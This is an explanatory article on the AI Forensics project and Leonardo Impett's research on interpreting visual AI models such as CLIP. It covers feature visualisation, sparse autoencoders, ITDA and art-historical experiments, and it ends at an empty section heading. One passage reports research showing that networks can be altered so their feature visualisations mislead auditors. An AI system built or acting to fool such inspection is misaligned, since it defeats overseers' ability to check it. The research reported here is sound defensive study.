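# Leonardo Impett and the AI Forensics project on interpreting visual AI

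## The AI Forensics project and Impett's part in it

AI Forensics was a research project in which five universities in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States studied visual AI, meaning computer systems that recognise, sort or generate pictures. It ran from 2022 to 2025, and its full title was "AI Forensics: Accountability through Interpretability in Visual AI Systems". Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs and what its internal parts represent. The researchers hoped it would help people hold those who build and use visual AI to account. Leonardo Impett, who works between computer vision and art history, led the Cambridge part. The project is separate from the European non-profit of the same name, which audits the algorithms of online platforms and describes that work in its *Annual Report 2023*.

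### Funding and partners

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, paid for AI Forensics through its programme "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future". The programme opened in 2017 to bring engineers and social scientists into joint projects, and had funded 21 multi-year projects by the time it closed, according to the foundation's *AI & Society*. AI Forensics won its grant in December 2021, as one of seven consortia in that round.

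HfG Karlsruhe, the coordinating university, put the grant at 1.4 million euros over three years in *HfG research group KIM receives full funding from the Volkswagen Foundation*. The foundation's database entry, *AI Forensics*, lists 1,283,800 euros and a term from 1 July 2022 to 31 December 2025, half a year longer than the partners first announced.

| University | Leader | Field |
|---|---|---|
| University of Arts and Design (HfG) Karlsruhe | Matteo Pasquinelli, coordinator | Media philosophy |
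| University of Kassel | Claude Draude | Gender and diversity in computing |
| University of Cambridge | Leonardo Impett | Digital humanities |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | Fabian Offert | German studies and digital humanities |
| Durham University | Noura Al Moubayed | Computer science |

The project started with four universities. When the consortium won the grant, Impett and Al Moubayed both worked in Durham's computer science department, and Impett's move to Cambridge added a fifth university. Pasquinelli also moved, to Ca' Foscari University in Venice, and continued to coordinate the project from there.

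### How a vision model learns

Most of the project members' arguments depend on a few facts about how engineers make these systems. A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. It receives a picture as a grid of numbers recording the colour and brightness of each point. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results to the next layer. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the design of the layers, connections and operations.

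Nobody chooses the weights. They start at random values, and a training program then runs examples (the training data) through the network and measures how far each output lies from the right answer. That measure of error is the loss, L. For every weight w, calculus gives the slope of the loss, that is, how much L would change if w changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

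w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step. After many steps the network gives mostly right answers, but no one has written down the rule it uses to reach them.

For years, vision models were usually trained on photographs labeled from a fixed list. ImageNet, the best-known collection, has around 14 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. Impett and Offert (2023) point out in *There Is a Digital Art History* that the labels carry no meaning for the network. A network can sort handwritten digits well without any information that 2 falls between 1 and 3. Its errors also reflect how things look in the images. One such network often confused birds with airplanes, since both tend to appear against the sky in photographs.

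Researchers soon found a use for the numbers inside the network as well as for its final answer. The values in one of the later layers form a long list, or vector, that serves as a compressed description of the picture. This list is the picture's embedding. If each embedding is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, then pictures that the network treats as alike lie in similar directions from the origin. The standard measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

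cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the two-dimensional vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the top is −12 + 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect the result, so (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 with (3, 4) even though it is twice as long.

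CLIP, the model Impett and Offert give the most attention, applies this measure to pictures and words together. OpenAI released it in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim, Hallacy and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for text, and both kinds of embedding share one vector space.

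Training uses batches of pictures paired with texts. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible matches, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. As the textbook *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains, training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the wrong ones. In a batch of four, the similarity is raised for four pairs and lowered for twelve. No one has to label anything by hand, because whoever posted a picture with a caption has already supplied the match.

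A model of this kind needs no fixed list of categories. To sort pictures into dogs and cats, a user computes the embeddings of "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and assigns each picture to the nearer phrase. The same procedure works for "violence" or "rhythm", which no list of objects would contain. Which phrase is nearer depends on the words people on the web happened to put beside pictures, and this is a large part of what makes CLIP interesting to an art historian.

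CLIP also has a practical advantage over earlier networks, which performed poorly on anything other than photographs. Impett (2024), in *Digital Art History as Critical AI*, reports that the network that won the 2015 ImageNet competition loses more than half its accuracy when finding objects in drawings, while CLIP's accuracy falls by only 16 percent. He attributes the difference partly to CLIP's larger and more varied training data.

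### Why accountability should need interpretability

The argument behind the project's title is that critics need evidence of how a system behaves and where its faults come from to hold someone to account for what it does. With visual AI, that evidence exists in forms no one can read unaided, such as millions of pictures or unlabelled weights. Critics therefore need tools that people outside computer science can use to make sense of datasets and models. The partners planned an open-source toolkit for civic organisations, universities and industry, alongside studies of particular uses of AI.

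Offert makes a related case with his Santa Barbara colleague Rita Raley, a scholar of literature and digital media. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, they want arguments about harm to start from specific models at specific points in time, whereas public debate tends to treat AI as one uniform thing. Their example is a classifier that fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach because it learned in training that a "cow" is an object in front of green pasture. Someone who knows this can go beyond complaining that the classifier sometimes errs, and can predict where it will err next and ask its makers why they tested it only on pastures.

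Investigators can establish harm without looking inside a model, so the claim is false if it rules this out. Without needing the model's weights, the non-profit AI Forensics and the group AlgorithmWatch put election questions to Microsoft's Bing Chat from automated browsers and found factual errors in a third of the answers, according to AI Forensics. The claim is more plausible where responsibility depends on the cause of a fault. Testing from outside can show that a system fails one group of people more than another without showing whether the data, the design or the operator is to blame.

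Keeping findings current is a harder problem. Offert and Raley concede that a finding about one model may be obsolete once engineers scale the model up, and they propose to treat each study as a snapshot. Ulrike Bischler, a funding officer at the Volkswagen Foundation, recalls that many projects in the funding programme had detailed results that were out of date by the time the teams presented them, because the software had changed. She thinks the lasting gains were in method and in general insight into ethical questions. An accountability project therefore needs methods that carry over to the next model, or it will always be reporting on systems that companies have already replaced.

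### Dataset, model and application

The project sorts its studies by three stages in the making of an AI system, which AI Forensics' *Subprojects* lists as dataset, model and application. To illustrate these stages, suppose a railway station installs cameras that compare passengers' faces with a police watchlist. A network turns each face into an embedding, and an alarm sounds when the embedding's cosine similarity to that of a face on the list exceeds 0.7. After some months, it emerges that the system keeps mistaking older women for one another.

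An investigator might begin by asking whose faces are in the dataset. If few of the photographs showed older women, the network had few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. The investigator might also ask whether the people pictured had consented. Adam Harvey, an artist and researcher whose catalogue of face-recognition datasets became part of the AI Forensics toolkit, found that developers had trained face-recognition systems on hundreds of millions of images from the internet. Most came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Harvey (2021) writes in *About* that developers routinely exploited permissive licences there for biometric purposes.

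If the photographs are well balanced, the fault may instead lie in the model. An architecture that shrinks every picture in its early layers could discard the fine lines that distinguish one older face from another, and adding more photographs would not restore them.

Even a model without this defect can do harm when it is used. Someone chose 0.7 as the threshold, and a lower one would catch more suspects but also stop more innocent people. If 100,000 passengers pass through each day and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand, officers will have to deal with a hundred innocent people a day. Studying the network's weights can't answer questions about the police, such as what officers do with those people, who put the names on the watchlist and whether a passenger can appeal.

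The stages matter because different people are responsible for each. A company that gathered the photographs can be held responsible for the dataset, engineers for the architecture, and the police for the threshold and the watchlist. Responsibility will be harder to divide in real cases, since a threshold that works well for one model may be reckless to use with another.

### The Cambridge part and Impett's route to it

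Cambridge took on datasets and models, and left applications mostly to the other partners. Its subject was what Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Accountability through Interpretability in Visual AI Systems* calls the "visual culture" of computer vision. Scholars of art use that term for the pictures that circulate in a society and the society's habits of looking at them. The Cambridge plan covered image generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E, the philosophy of vision implicit in network architectures, and the theoretical assumptions behind models that join text and image. It also included using methods from digital art history, which deals with large collections of pictures, to criticise the datasets of computer vision.

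Impett came to these questions as an engineer. He grew up and studied in Cambridge, and spent a summer at Microsoft Research in Cairo working on an algorithm meant to pick out the "prettiest" photographs. In *Dr Leo Impett*, an interview with Selwyn, his Cambridge college, he recalls that filtering out blurred shots was harmless enough. But as such algorithms improved, "pretty" came to reflect the tastes of technology workers and of the amateur photographers who had supplied the training pictures. Years later he returned to the subject in a conference talk, *The Industrial Automation of Aesthetics in Machine Vision* (2023), where he argued that current systems for recognising and generating images rest on specific and arbitrary measures of beauty.

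He moved into art history during his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. His supervisors were Sabine Süsstrunk, who works on computational imaging, and the literary historian Franco Moretti, known for "distant reading", the computer analysis of more texts than any one person could read. Impett applied the idea to Renaissance paintings in his thesis, which EPFL lists as "Painting by Numbers". Before finishing it, he had held a fellowship at Harvard's centre for Renaissance studies in Florence and taken up a research post at an art-historical institute in Rome. He then took a post in computer science at Durham, and later moved to Cambridge. He is now Associate Professor in Digital Humanities in Cambridge's Faculty of English, on leave until 2030 to lead a research group called Machine Visual Culture at the Bibliotheca Hertziana, the Max Planck Institute for Art History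 in Rome, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr. Leonardo Impett*.

In the Selwyn interview, Impett says he applies art history to AI because researchers on language models have always talked to linguists and literary scholars, whereas computer vision developed "with almost no serious theory of images behind it". The Cambridge plan rests on a more careful version of this idea. If an architecture has an implicit philosophy of vision, then its designers did have ideas about seeing, and the task is to work out what they were.

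*Leonardo Impett*, published by AI Forensics, lists his work in the project. Besides the two articles already named, it includes a journal article on recognising hand poses in early modern paintings, a conference paper on systems that navigate by following verbal instructions, and talks on the history of machine vision and on measures of beauty. In May 2025 he organised a conference in Rome, Machine Bildwissenschaft, whose title borrows the German word for the scholarly study of images. The list also includes a subproject on network architectures, "Scopic regimes of neural wiring", and a pre-launch event for *Vector Media*, his 2026 book with Offert.

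Impett also supervised the work of Eleanor Dare, an artist and programmer who made an "AI Untoolkit" of exercises, jokes, drawings and artists' books for the Cambridge part of the project. In *AI Forensics*, Dare compares much of the usual talk about bias to talk of "bad apples" in a corrupt organisation, and argues that correcting the data would not change the ideology and institutions behind AI. Dare stresses that these views are personal and that the other partners may not share them. Impett also thinks that attention to training data misses something, but he looks for it in the architecture, which an engineer could in principle change. Dare objects to corporate power, which no change to a network would address.

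## What the project's teams mean by interpreting a model

Members of AI Forensics used the word "interpretation" for three kinds of work. In Santa Barbara, Offert examined the pictures that researchers generate to show what a network responds to. The Durham team broke a model's internal activity into parts that a person can name. In Karlsruhe and Kassel, researchers looked at where the data for AI systems come from and what institutions do with the finished systems. Each kind of work needs its own test, because an easily read picture can still mislead and a model can do harm in use even if all its parts have names.

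### Reading pictures made from a network

Feature visualisation generates an image to which a chosen part of a network responds strongly. It uses the same calculus as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. A researcher picks a unit, such as a single neuron, and feeds the network an image x of random noise. The unit's activation, a, measures how strongly it responds. The program then moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

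x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

After many steps the image may contain curves, textures or whole objects. A group around Chris Olah, whose work continued at OpenAI and led to the founding of the AI company Anthropic, used such images to study vision networks neuron by neuron. The images suggest a neat hierarchy, in which a network first detects curves and textures, then assembles them into objects.

Offert, in *Maschineninterpretation mit Interpretationsmaschinen*, his 2023 report on the project, argues that the images are least informative when they are easiest to read. His reasoning runs as follows:

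1. Without filtering, the procedure yields an image that consists entirely of high-frequency detail, which people see as noise.
2. Researchers get a legible image only by removing high frequencies repeatedly while the image takes shape.
3. The network does respond to that detail, so the filter removes what is peculiar to machine vision.
4. The more legible the image, therefore, the less it reveals about how the network sees.

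High-frequency detail is brightness that changes from one pixel to the next, as in a row of pixels with the values 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 9. A filter that averages each pixel with its neighbour turns this row into 4.5 everywhere, and the stripes vanish. The same filter turns the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 into 0, 0, 4.5, 9, 9, so the edge remains but is softer. If a unit responds to fine stripes, a filtered image will not show that response.

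Offert attributes the noise to a tendency to rely on texture more than shape, which he finds in almost all neural architectures. His example is a picture of an elephant with the fur of a cat, which a network classifies as a cat. This doesn't quite show that networks respond to detail people can't see, because people can see cat fur, and filtered images are full of textures, especially those made from a network's early layers. Adversarial examples are better evidence, since they are pictures altered so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the network's classification changes.

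The preference for texture may also be weaker in newer models. CLIP's relative success with drawings suggests this, because a drawing keeps an object's outline but loses most of its surface texture. This evidence is indirect, since drawings differ from photographs in other ways too. But if Impett is right that CLIP's success with drawings comes partly from its training data, the architecture alone does not explain a preference for texture.

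Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict a network's responses, and reported the results in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants reference images that drew the strongest and weakest responses from one part of a network, then asked which of two new photographs would also draw a strong response from that part. Participants were right 82 percent of the time with feature visualisations as references and 92 percent with ordinary photographs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw only one reference image, as readers of published papers often do, the scores fell to 65 percent for visualisations and 73 percent for photographs.

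These results count against the idea that more legible images are always less informative. People did learn something from the filtered images, and they learned more from photographs, the most legible images. Offert could reply that the experiment tested only responses to photographs, so it could not detect a sensitivity to patterns that people don't see. That reply would defend the claim that feature visualisations leave something out, but not the claim that they become less informative as they become clearer.

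*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives a more serious reason to distrust feature visualisations. The researchers built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They took a unit that responds to feathers and added a small classifier that can tell a photograph from a synthetic visualisation. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but during feature visualisation the classifier switches it to a different signal, and the resulting image shows a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

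A company could in principle use this trick to deceive an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that will ever be a realistic threat. They also found that in networks nobody had tampered with, visualisations take largely different paths through the layers than natural images do. This supports Offert's suspicion better than the evidence about texture does, because an image that the network processes in an unusual way is poor evidence of how it processes photographs.

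Offert had earlier been more hopeful, and in *Images of Image Machines* (2018) recommended feature visualisation to art historians, provided that they took account of its "peculiar representational status". The experiments fit this earlier position better than the later one. A feature visualisation can suggest what a unit responds to, but someone then has to check the suggestion against real pictures.

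### Breaking internal activity into parts

The Durham team worked with numbers instead of pictures, and with language models instead of vision models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector, called an activation, for every token. An activation's individual entries are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

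A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few components from a large learned set. Its first half turns the activation x into a longer list f, and its second half uses f to rebuild an approximation x̂:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function σ leaves most entries of f at zero, and each entry that isn't zero switches on one component, or "latent". In its basic form, training minimises

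‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. S(f) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Researchers then name a latent by reading the text passages that activate it.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the model's true components. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Patrick Leask is a doctoral student at Durham, and his co-authors include Noura Al Moubayed. The paper defines a set of components as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no component breaks down into smaller ones.

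To test completeness, they trained autoencoders of eight sizes on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents reduced the error, which shows that the smaller autoencoder lacked something. Others increased it because they duplicated latents already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the next size down.

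An autoencoder's latents may not be atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape, but a blue square needs two at once. An autoencoder with nine latents can give every combination its own and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, although "blue square" is no more basic than "blue". To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latents of a large one. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and, less usefully, words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the original latents.

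The components an auditor finds in a model will depend on the size of the autoencoder, which matters for accountability. One auditor might report a component for Einstein where another reports one for scientists and one for Germany, and neither would be wrong. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task or to look for other methods. Their evidence comes from two language models and doesn't cover the largest autoencoders.

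One such method, from Durham, is *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025), which replaces the learned latents with a dictionary of activations taken from real text. To describe a new activation, the program finds the dictionary entry that matches it best, subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats the search on what is left for a fixed number of rounds. If the remaining error is above a chosen threshold, the program adds the new activation to the dictionary.

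Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the program may use only one entry to describe (3, 4). It picks (0, 1) with a coefficient of 4, which leaves (3, 0) and a squared error of 9. If the threshold is 5, the program scales (3, 4) to length 1 and adds the result, (0.6, 0.8), to the dictionary. It can then describe (3, 4) exactly, as 5 times the new entry.

Building a dictionary this way took about 8 minutes on GPT-2, compared with two to eight hours for a sparse autoencoder, and used about a million tokens of text instead of hundreds of millions. The team could therefore apply ITDA to the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, at a time when the largest model with a public sparse autoencoder had 27 billion. But the results are less accurate. On the small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than the original type of sparse autoencoder but worse than newer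 types, and on Google's Gemma 2 it did much worse. Leask and colleagues do not recommend ITDA where good autoencoders already exist.

Each dictionary entry comes already labelled with the passage and token that produced it. In Llama, an entry from the word "surprising" also responded to other expressions of surprise. But labels can mislead. Another entry, from a passage advertising homework help, responded to offers of help to students, but its labelled token gave little hint of this. The team picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the labels are right.

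The labels also make it possible to compare models. Two networks can do the same job with quite different activations, so these can't be compared directly, but two dictionaries built from the same text can. Leask and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the number of entries the dictionaries share by the number that appear in either. They tested this measure on copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. The task was to match each layer in one copy to the corresponding layer in another. CKA and SVCCA are older measures that work on the activations themselves, and the relative method compares each activation with a fixed set of examples.

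| Method | Layers matched, GPT-2 small | Layers matched, GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 50% | 44% |
| CKA | 69% | 61% |
| Relative method | 87% | 78% |
| ITDA | 88% | 89% |

This may be the most useful result from Durham for AI Forensics, since an auditor could use a comparison that needs few resources to see how much has changed when a company replaces a model. The paper leaves that use to future work and doesn't cover images, although the project was about visual AI.

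### Following AI into use

Exposing.ai, the catalogue of face-recognition datasets by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, interprets a system without examining its network. KIM's *exposing ai* (2021), an announcement by the critical AI research group at HfG Karlsruhe, describes a search engine, initially covering six datasets, in which people enter their Flickr username to see whether their photographs were included. Harvey's earlier work had focused on MegaFace, a set of 3.5 million Flickr images intended for non-commercial research, and according to KIM he found that companies around the world had used it to improve their products. Accountability needs this kind of evidence because it connects particular photographs to the particular companies that used them. However, the search finds photographs only by the username of the person who uploaded them, so someone whose face appears in a stranger's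 album would have to know the stranger's username.

Arif Kornweitz, a doctoral researcher in Karlsruhe, studies humanitarian organisations that use AI to forecast wars, epidemics, food shortages and migration. KIM (2022) outlines his argument that these forecasts do more than measure conflict and belong to a long history of attempts to pacify foreign societies by gathering knowledge about them. A forecast could be accurate and still serve that purpose, so testing its accuracy would not settle whether he is right.

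For the Kassel group, interpretation begins before a system exists, with designers' decisions about what to build. The group asked how designers might build AI systems differently if they started from feminist and postcolonial studies of science. One of its researchers, Goda Klumbytė, proposes cartography, a method of mapping language models together with the labour and social relations around them. She also argues that explanations of AI should include bodily and emotional knowledge.

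In Santa Barbara, Offert turned from images to proteins. AI Forensics' *Interpretability and Accountability of AI Systems in the Sciences* explains the choice by citing the common claim that protein folding is AI's only success that isn't merely decorative. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists have compared such chains to language since the mid-twentieth century. Models that predict the shape use the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, to relate the amino acids in a chain to one another. One of them, Meta's ESM2, learns by guessing amino acids that the training program has hidden or altered.

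In *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card*, Offert, Kim and Cai (2024) argue that the success of these models does not show that proteins are a language. Even when a transformer's input is text, software first cuts the words into fragments, turns each fragment into a vector and adds numbers that encode its position. The network therefore processes points in a continuous space rather than language, and such a space suits a physical process at least as well as it suits grammar. On this view, treating proteins as text is an indirect step that lets scientists reason about sequences.

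The argument is historical and conceptual, but it goes too far if it means that nothing linguistic survives the conversion into numbers. A recording turns speech into numbers without destroying its grammar, and the Durham team found components for surprise and for the word "How" in vectors of this kind. The argument is still right on the narrower point that a transformer working on a sequence is weak evidence that the sequence is a language.

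### The promised toolkit

These studies were meant to depend on one another. At the launch in July 2022, KIM announced that the case studies would show the planned open-source toolkit in use. A year later, Offert said the team planned to catalogue the techniques that explain AI through images, study how each one makes its pictures, and then offer a selection as interactive tools on a website with a knowledge base.

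AI Forensics lists three subprojects as parts of the toolkit. The table compares the aim of each with what the project's website shows for it.

| Subproject | Aim | Listed results |
|---|---|---|
| Latent mechanistic interpretability (Durham) | A benchmark for how far a model's workings can be interpreted | Papers and posters, mostly on sparse autoencoders and ITDA |
| Exploratory machine learning interfaces (Cambridge) | Several interactive teaching interfaces | Eleanor Dare's documents on arts workshops, with generated images |
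| Exposing.ai (Karlsruhe) | A catalogue of face-recognition datasets and their origins | A search function and studies of individual datasets |

The Durham benchmark was meant to use models trained to interpret other models. AI Forensics' *Latent mechanistic interpretability* reports encouraging early results on small tables of data and a plan to move on to vision, but it lists no finished benchmark or interpretability method for images. The team published the code for ITDA, which is useful to programmers but of little help to a civic organisation. The Cambridge work also changed direction. AI Forensics' *Exploratory machine learning interfaces* still gives interactive interfaces as the aim, but the material it offers is the "Untoolkit", in which Dare questions the idea of fixing AI with a toolkit.

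That leaves Exposing.ai as the only listed tool that a member of the public could simply use, and it went online in January 2021, almost a year before the project won its grant. Offert's website of image techniques is not among the listed results. CLIP-MAP and 2D CLIP, Impett's tools for studying CLIP, could fill part of the gap, but the project's site doesn't count them as part of the toolkit. On this evidence, the project produced useful research and teaching material but did not deliver the shared toolkit it had announced.

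### Where the approaches met

The researchers talked to one another. AI Forensics' *Interpretability* records an internal workshop in Berlin and a colloquium on language models and semiotics, the study of signs. The fullest public meeting was a two-day symposium in Berlin in July 2025. Its programme, AI Forensics' *Interpreting intelligent machines?* (2025), includes the question of whether the traditional interpretation of texts and the reverse engineering of neural networks share an act of interpretation.

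Impett and Leask both spoke on the panel "Vector epistemology". Impett asked whether CLIP is a model of vision or of visual culture, and Leask argued for looking beyond sparse autoencoders. A discussion followed on what kinds of knowledge and practice go into interpreting AI. Kornweitz spoke the next day, on a panel about statistics that also included a talk on medicine. The symposium ended with plans for two books, another workshop and an anthology of "boundary concepts" (ideas that several disciplines can share).

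None of this work is a joint study. Exposing.ai is the only subproject that the site labels as both a tool and a case study, and it examines datasets rather than the inside of a model. The Durham papers analyse activations but do not study how any system is used, and the humanitarian study is not among the listed applications of Durham's methods.

Yet the approaches would fit together well. Each entry in an ITDA dictionary for CLIP's image network would be labeled with a real picture. Borowski's experiment suggests that people learn more from such pictures than from synthetic ones, and no filter would have removed the detail that concerned Offert. An art historian could then examine which pictures the model uses to describe others, and use Harvey's methods to trace where those pictures came from. ITDA would first have to be extended from language to vision, which Durham had planned.

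## Studying CLIP through collections of pictures

People can find out what CLIP has learned without examining the network's internals. In "There Is a Digital Art History", Impett and Offert run well-known pictures through it and look for odd scores. They circulated the article in 2023, and the journal *Visual Resources* published the final version in 2024. The title answers a question that Johanna Drucker, a scholar of visual culture, asked in the same journal in 2013, which was whether a "digital" art history existed. She meant more than digitised art history, of which online picture archives are an example, and she had not yet seen a computer method that changed how scholars understood art.

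### From objects to concepts

Impett and Offert show Google's image-recognition service recognising Van Gogh's painted chair as a chair. In 2012 the art historian Horst Bredekamp had said, citing specialists, that no computer would do this even in a thousand years. Art historians had already been using object recognition for years when Impett and Offert wrote. The two count face and pose detection as object recognition because it also picks out definite things in a picture. Impett's article on hand poses in early modern paintings takes this older approach, as does his work with Moretti on the expressive gestures that the art historian Aby Warburg had traced through European art.

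Velázquez's *Las Meninas* (1656) shows the limits of the approach. Velázquez painted himself at work on a canvas that viewers see only from behind. Google's service finds the people, the dog and the easel, which it labels "furniture", but it has no label for a picture about making pictures. Impett and Offert then used CLIP to search the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York for "Las Meninas", although the painting itself hangs in Madrid. The results included Richard Hamilton's version with figures from Picasso, and photographs by Joel Meyerowitz and Robert Doisneau that also play on who is looking at whom. Impett and Offert attribute the Hamilton result to the print's composition. But the print has "Meninas" in its title, so the training data may have paired the image with that word.

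CLIP also recognizes drawings better than older networks do. Radford and colleagues compared it with a ResNet, an older network that matched its 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet photographs. On sketches of the same categories, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the ResNet 25.2. In his *Art Bulletin* essay, *Digital Art History as Critical AI*, Impett reports CLIP's loss as 16 percent, but it is 16 percentage points, or 21 percent of its accuracy. The ResNet lost 67 percent, so Impett's contrast between CLIP and older networks still holds. He adds that the few studies joining machine vision to art history have had little influence on the rest of the discipline.

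Some of the 2023 article is now dated because it describes the models of that time. Impett and Offert noted that CLIP was poor at counting and at spatial relations, and that vision models were often not good enough to detect cancer or drive a car. The article's experiments concern a model's associations rather than its abilities, so they don't depend on these remarks.

### The argument for reading a model through pictures

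Critics of earlier vision models usually went to the training data. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen exposed racist and sexist categories in ImageNet, including one for "terrorist" that consisted almost entirely of people of Middle Eastern descent. Impett and Offert call this dataset critique, and think that it no longer works for multimodal models, which learn from text and images together. Their alternative rests on three premises and a conclusion:

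1. The training sets of multimodal models are too large for people to look through, and companies often keep them secret.
2. A model trained on pictures and captions from the web acquires concepts that belong to a particular culture.
3. When scholars run a collection they know through the model, its misreadings expose those concepts.
4. Anyone who uses the model to study pictures is therefore also studying the model.

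Impett and Offert call the culturally specific ways of seeing that a model has acquired its "machine visual culture". Impett (2025), in *They are locking the black boxes*, uses CLIP to argue similarly that AI models produce their own "optical strata". Other art historians see the faults of AI mainly as a reason for caution. Drimmer and Nygren (2023), in *Art History and AI*, propose ten axioms for scholars to consider before starting AI projects. Impett and Offert instead want scholars to study the faults themselves.

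Their strongest claim is that any coherent analysis of images with multimodal AI must also be a critique of the model. This holds for claims about whole collections, which are the kind digital art historians most want to make, but it goes too far for simple uses. A curator who searches for chairs and checks each result by eye doesn't need a theory of CLIP. However, she won't see the chairs that CLIP ranked low, so a claim about how many chairs the museum owns would depend on the model.

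### Where CLIP finds Paris

For their first experiment, Impett and Offert collected 10,000 Google Street View images of Paris at regular intervals of latitude and longitude. They measured how similar each was to the text "A photo of Paris" and coloured a map of the city by score. The scores were highest within about four kilometres of the Île de la Cité, especially at landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and much lower further out. One of the lowest-scoring images shows the car park of a modern nine-storey housing development.

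"A photo of Los Angeles" produced a different map, scattered and fairly even, with a few high scores mostly on the outskirts. The top image was an empty road between low industrial buildings. The top image for New York was a bus in front of a large brutalist office building, in one of the most "dystopian" parts of the city. The most "dystopian" image came from inside a laser-tag venue. Impett and Offert conclude that CLIP associates the word "Paris" with a symbolic city of monuments and boulevards, shaped by tourism and national identity.

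The Los Angeles map strengthens the result because it shows that the centre of Paris doesn't score highly for any city's name. But CLIP may be responding to grand old buildings in general. Scoring the same images against "a photo of a famous monument" would test this. If the resulting map looked like the one for Paris, the experiment would reveal little about Paris in particular.

Many people would also call the Arc de Triomphe more Parisian than a car park. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP reproduces a familiar stereotype, and gives no sign that it sees in a way unique to machines. The stereotype can still matter in use, since a publisher who used CLIP to choose pictures of Paris would get few of the places on the outskirts where many Parisians live.

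### Naked and nude

The second experiment uses the distinction between "naked" and "nude", which most European languages don't make. The art historian Kenneth Clark wrote in 1956 that nakedness implied embarrassment, whereas the nude was a "balanced, prosperous and confident body". The critic John Berger replied in 1972 that a naked body becomes a nude only when someone sees it as an object. Impett and Offert took 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago and plotted each by its similarity to "naked" on one axis and "nude" on the other.

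The points formed a thick diagonal line, because pictures that scored highly for one word also scored highly for the other. Impett and Offert were interested in the small departures from that line. Jules Joseph Lefebvre's reclining *Odalisque* (1874) scored as more nude than naked, as did many other women sitting or lying down. Ferdinand Hodler's *Day (Truth)*, in which a woman stands facing the viewer with her arms outstretched, scored as more naked than nude. So did the classical male statues, including a Hercules after Lysippos, a sculptor whom Clark credited with some of the finest nudes in art. Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's bare torso had the highest score on both axes.

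Experts disagree about the right reading of these pictures, so it is hard to call any of the scores a misreading. Hodler's upright, confident figure should be a nude by Clark's definition. By Berger's definition, CLIP may have placed both Hodler's figure and the odalisques displayed for a viewer well. The experiment might then show that web captions follow Berger's usage more closely than Clark's, which would be interesting but not an error in the model.

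Impett and Offert suggest that CLIP's "nude" is strongly gendered. But except for men painted together with women, nearly all the unclothed men in the sample are statues, so it is hard to separate the effect of gender from that of medium. The Art Institute's copy of the Aphrodite of Knidos, a statue of a woman, also scored as more naked than nude, which suggests that medium matters. Impett and Offert stated in the preprint that CLIP's "nude" depends on medium as well as gender, but in the journal version they only raise this as a question.

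Posture is another possible explanation, since Hodler's woman is painted but standing. "Reclining nude" is a common title for paintings, so a model trained on captions could easily link "nude" to the reclining pose. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need enough pictures of men and women in each combination of medium and pose to compare group averages.

### How small the differences are

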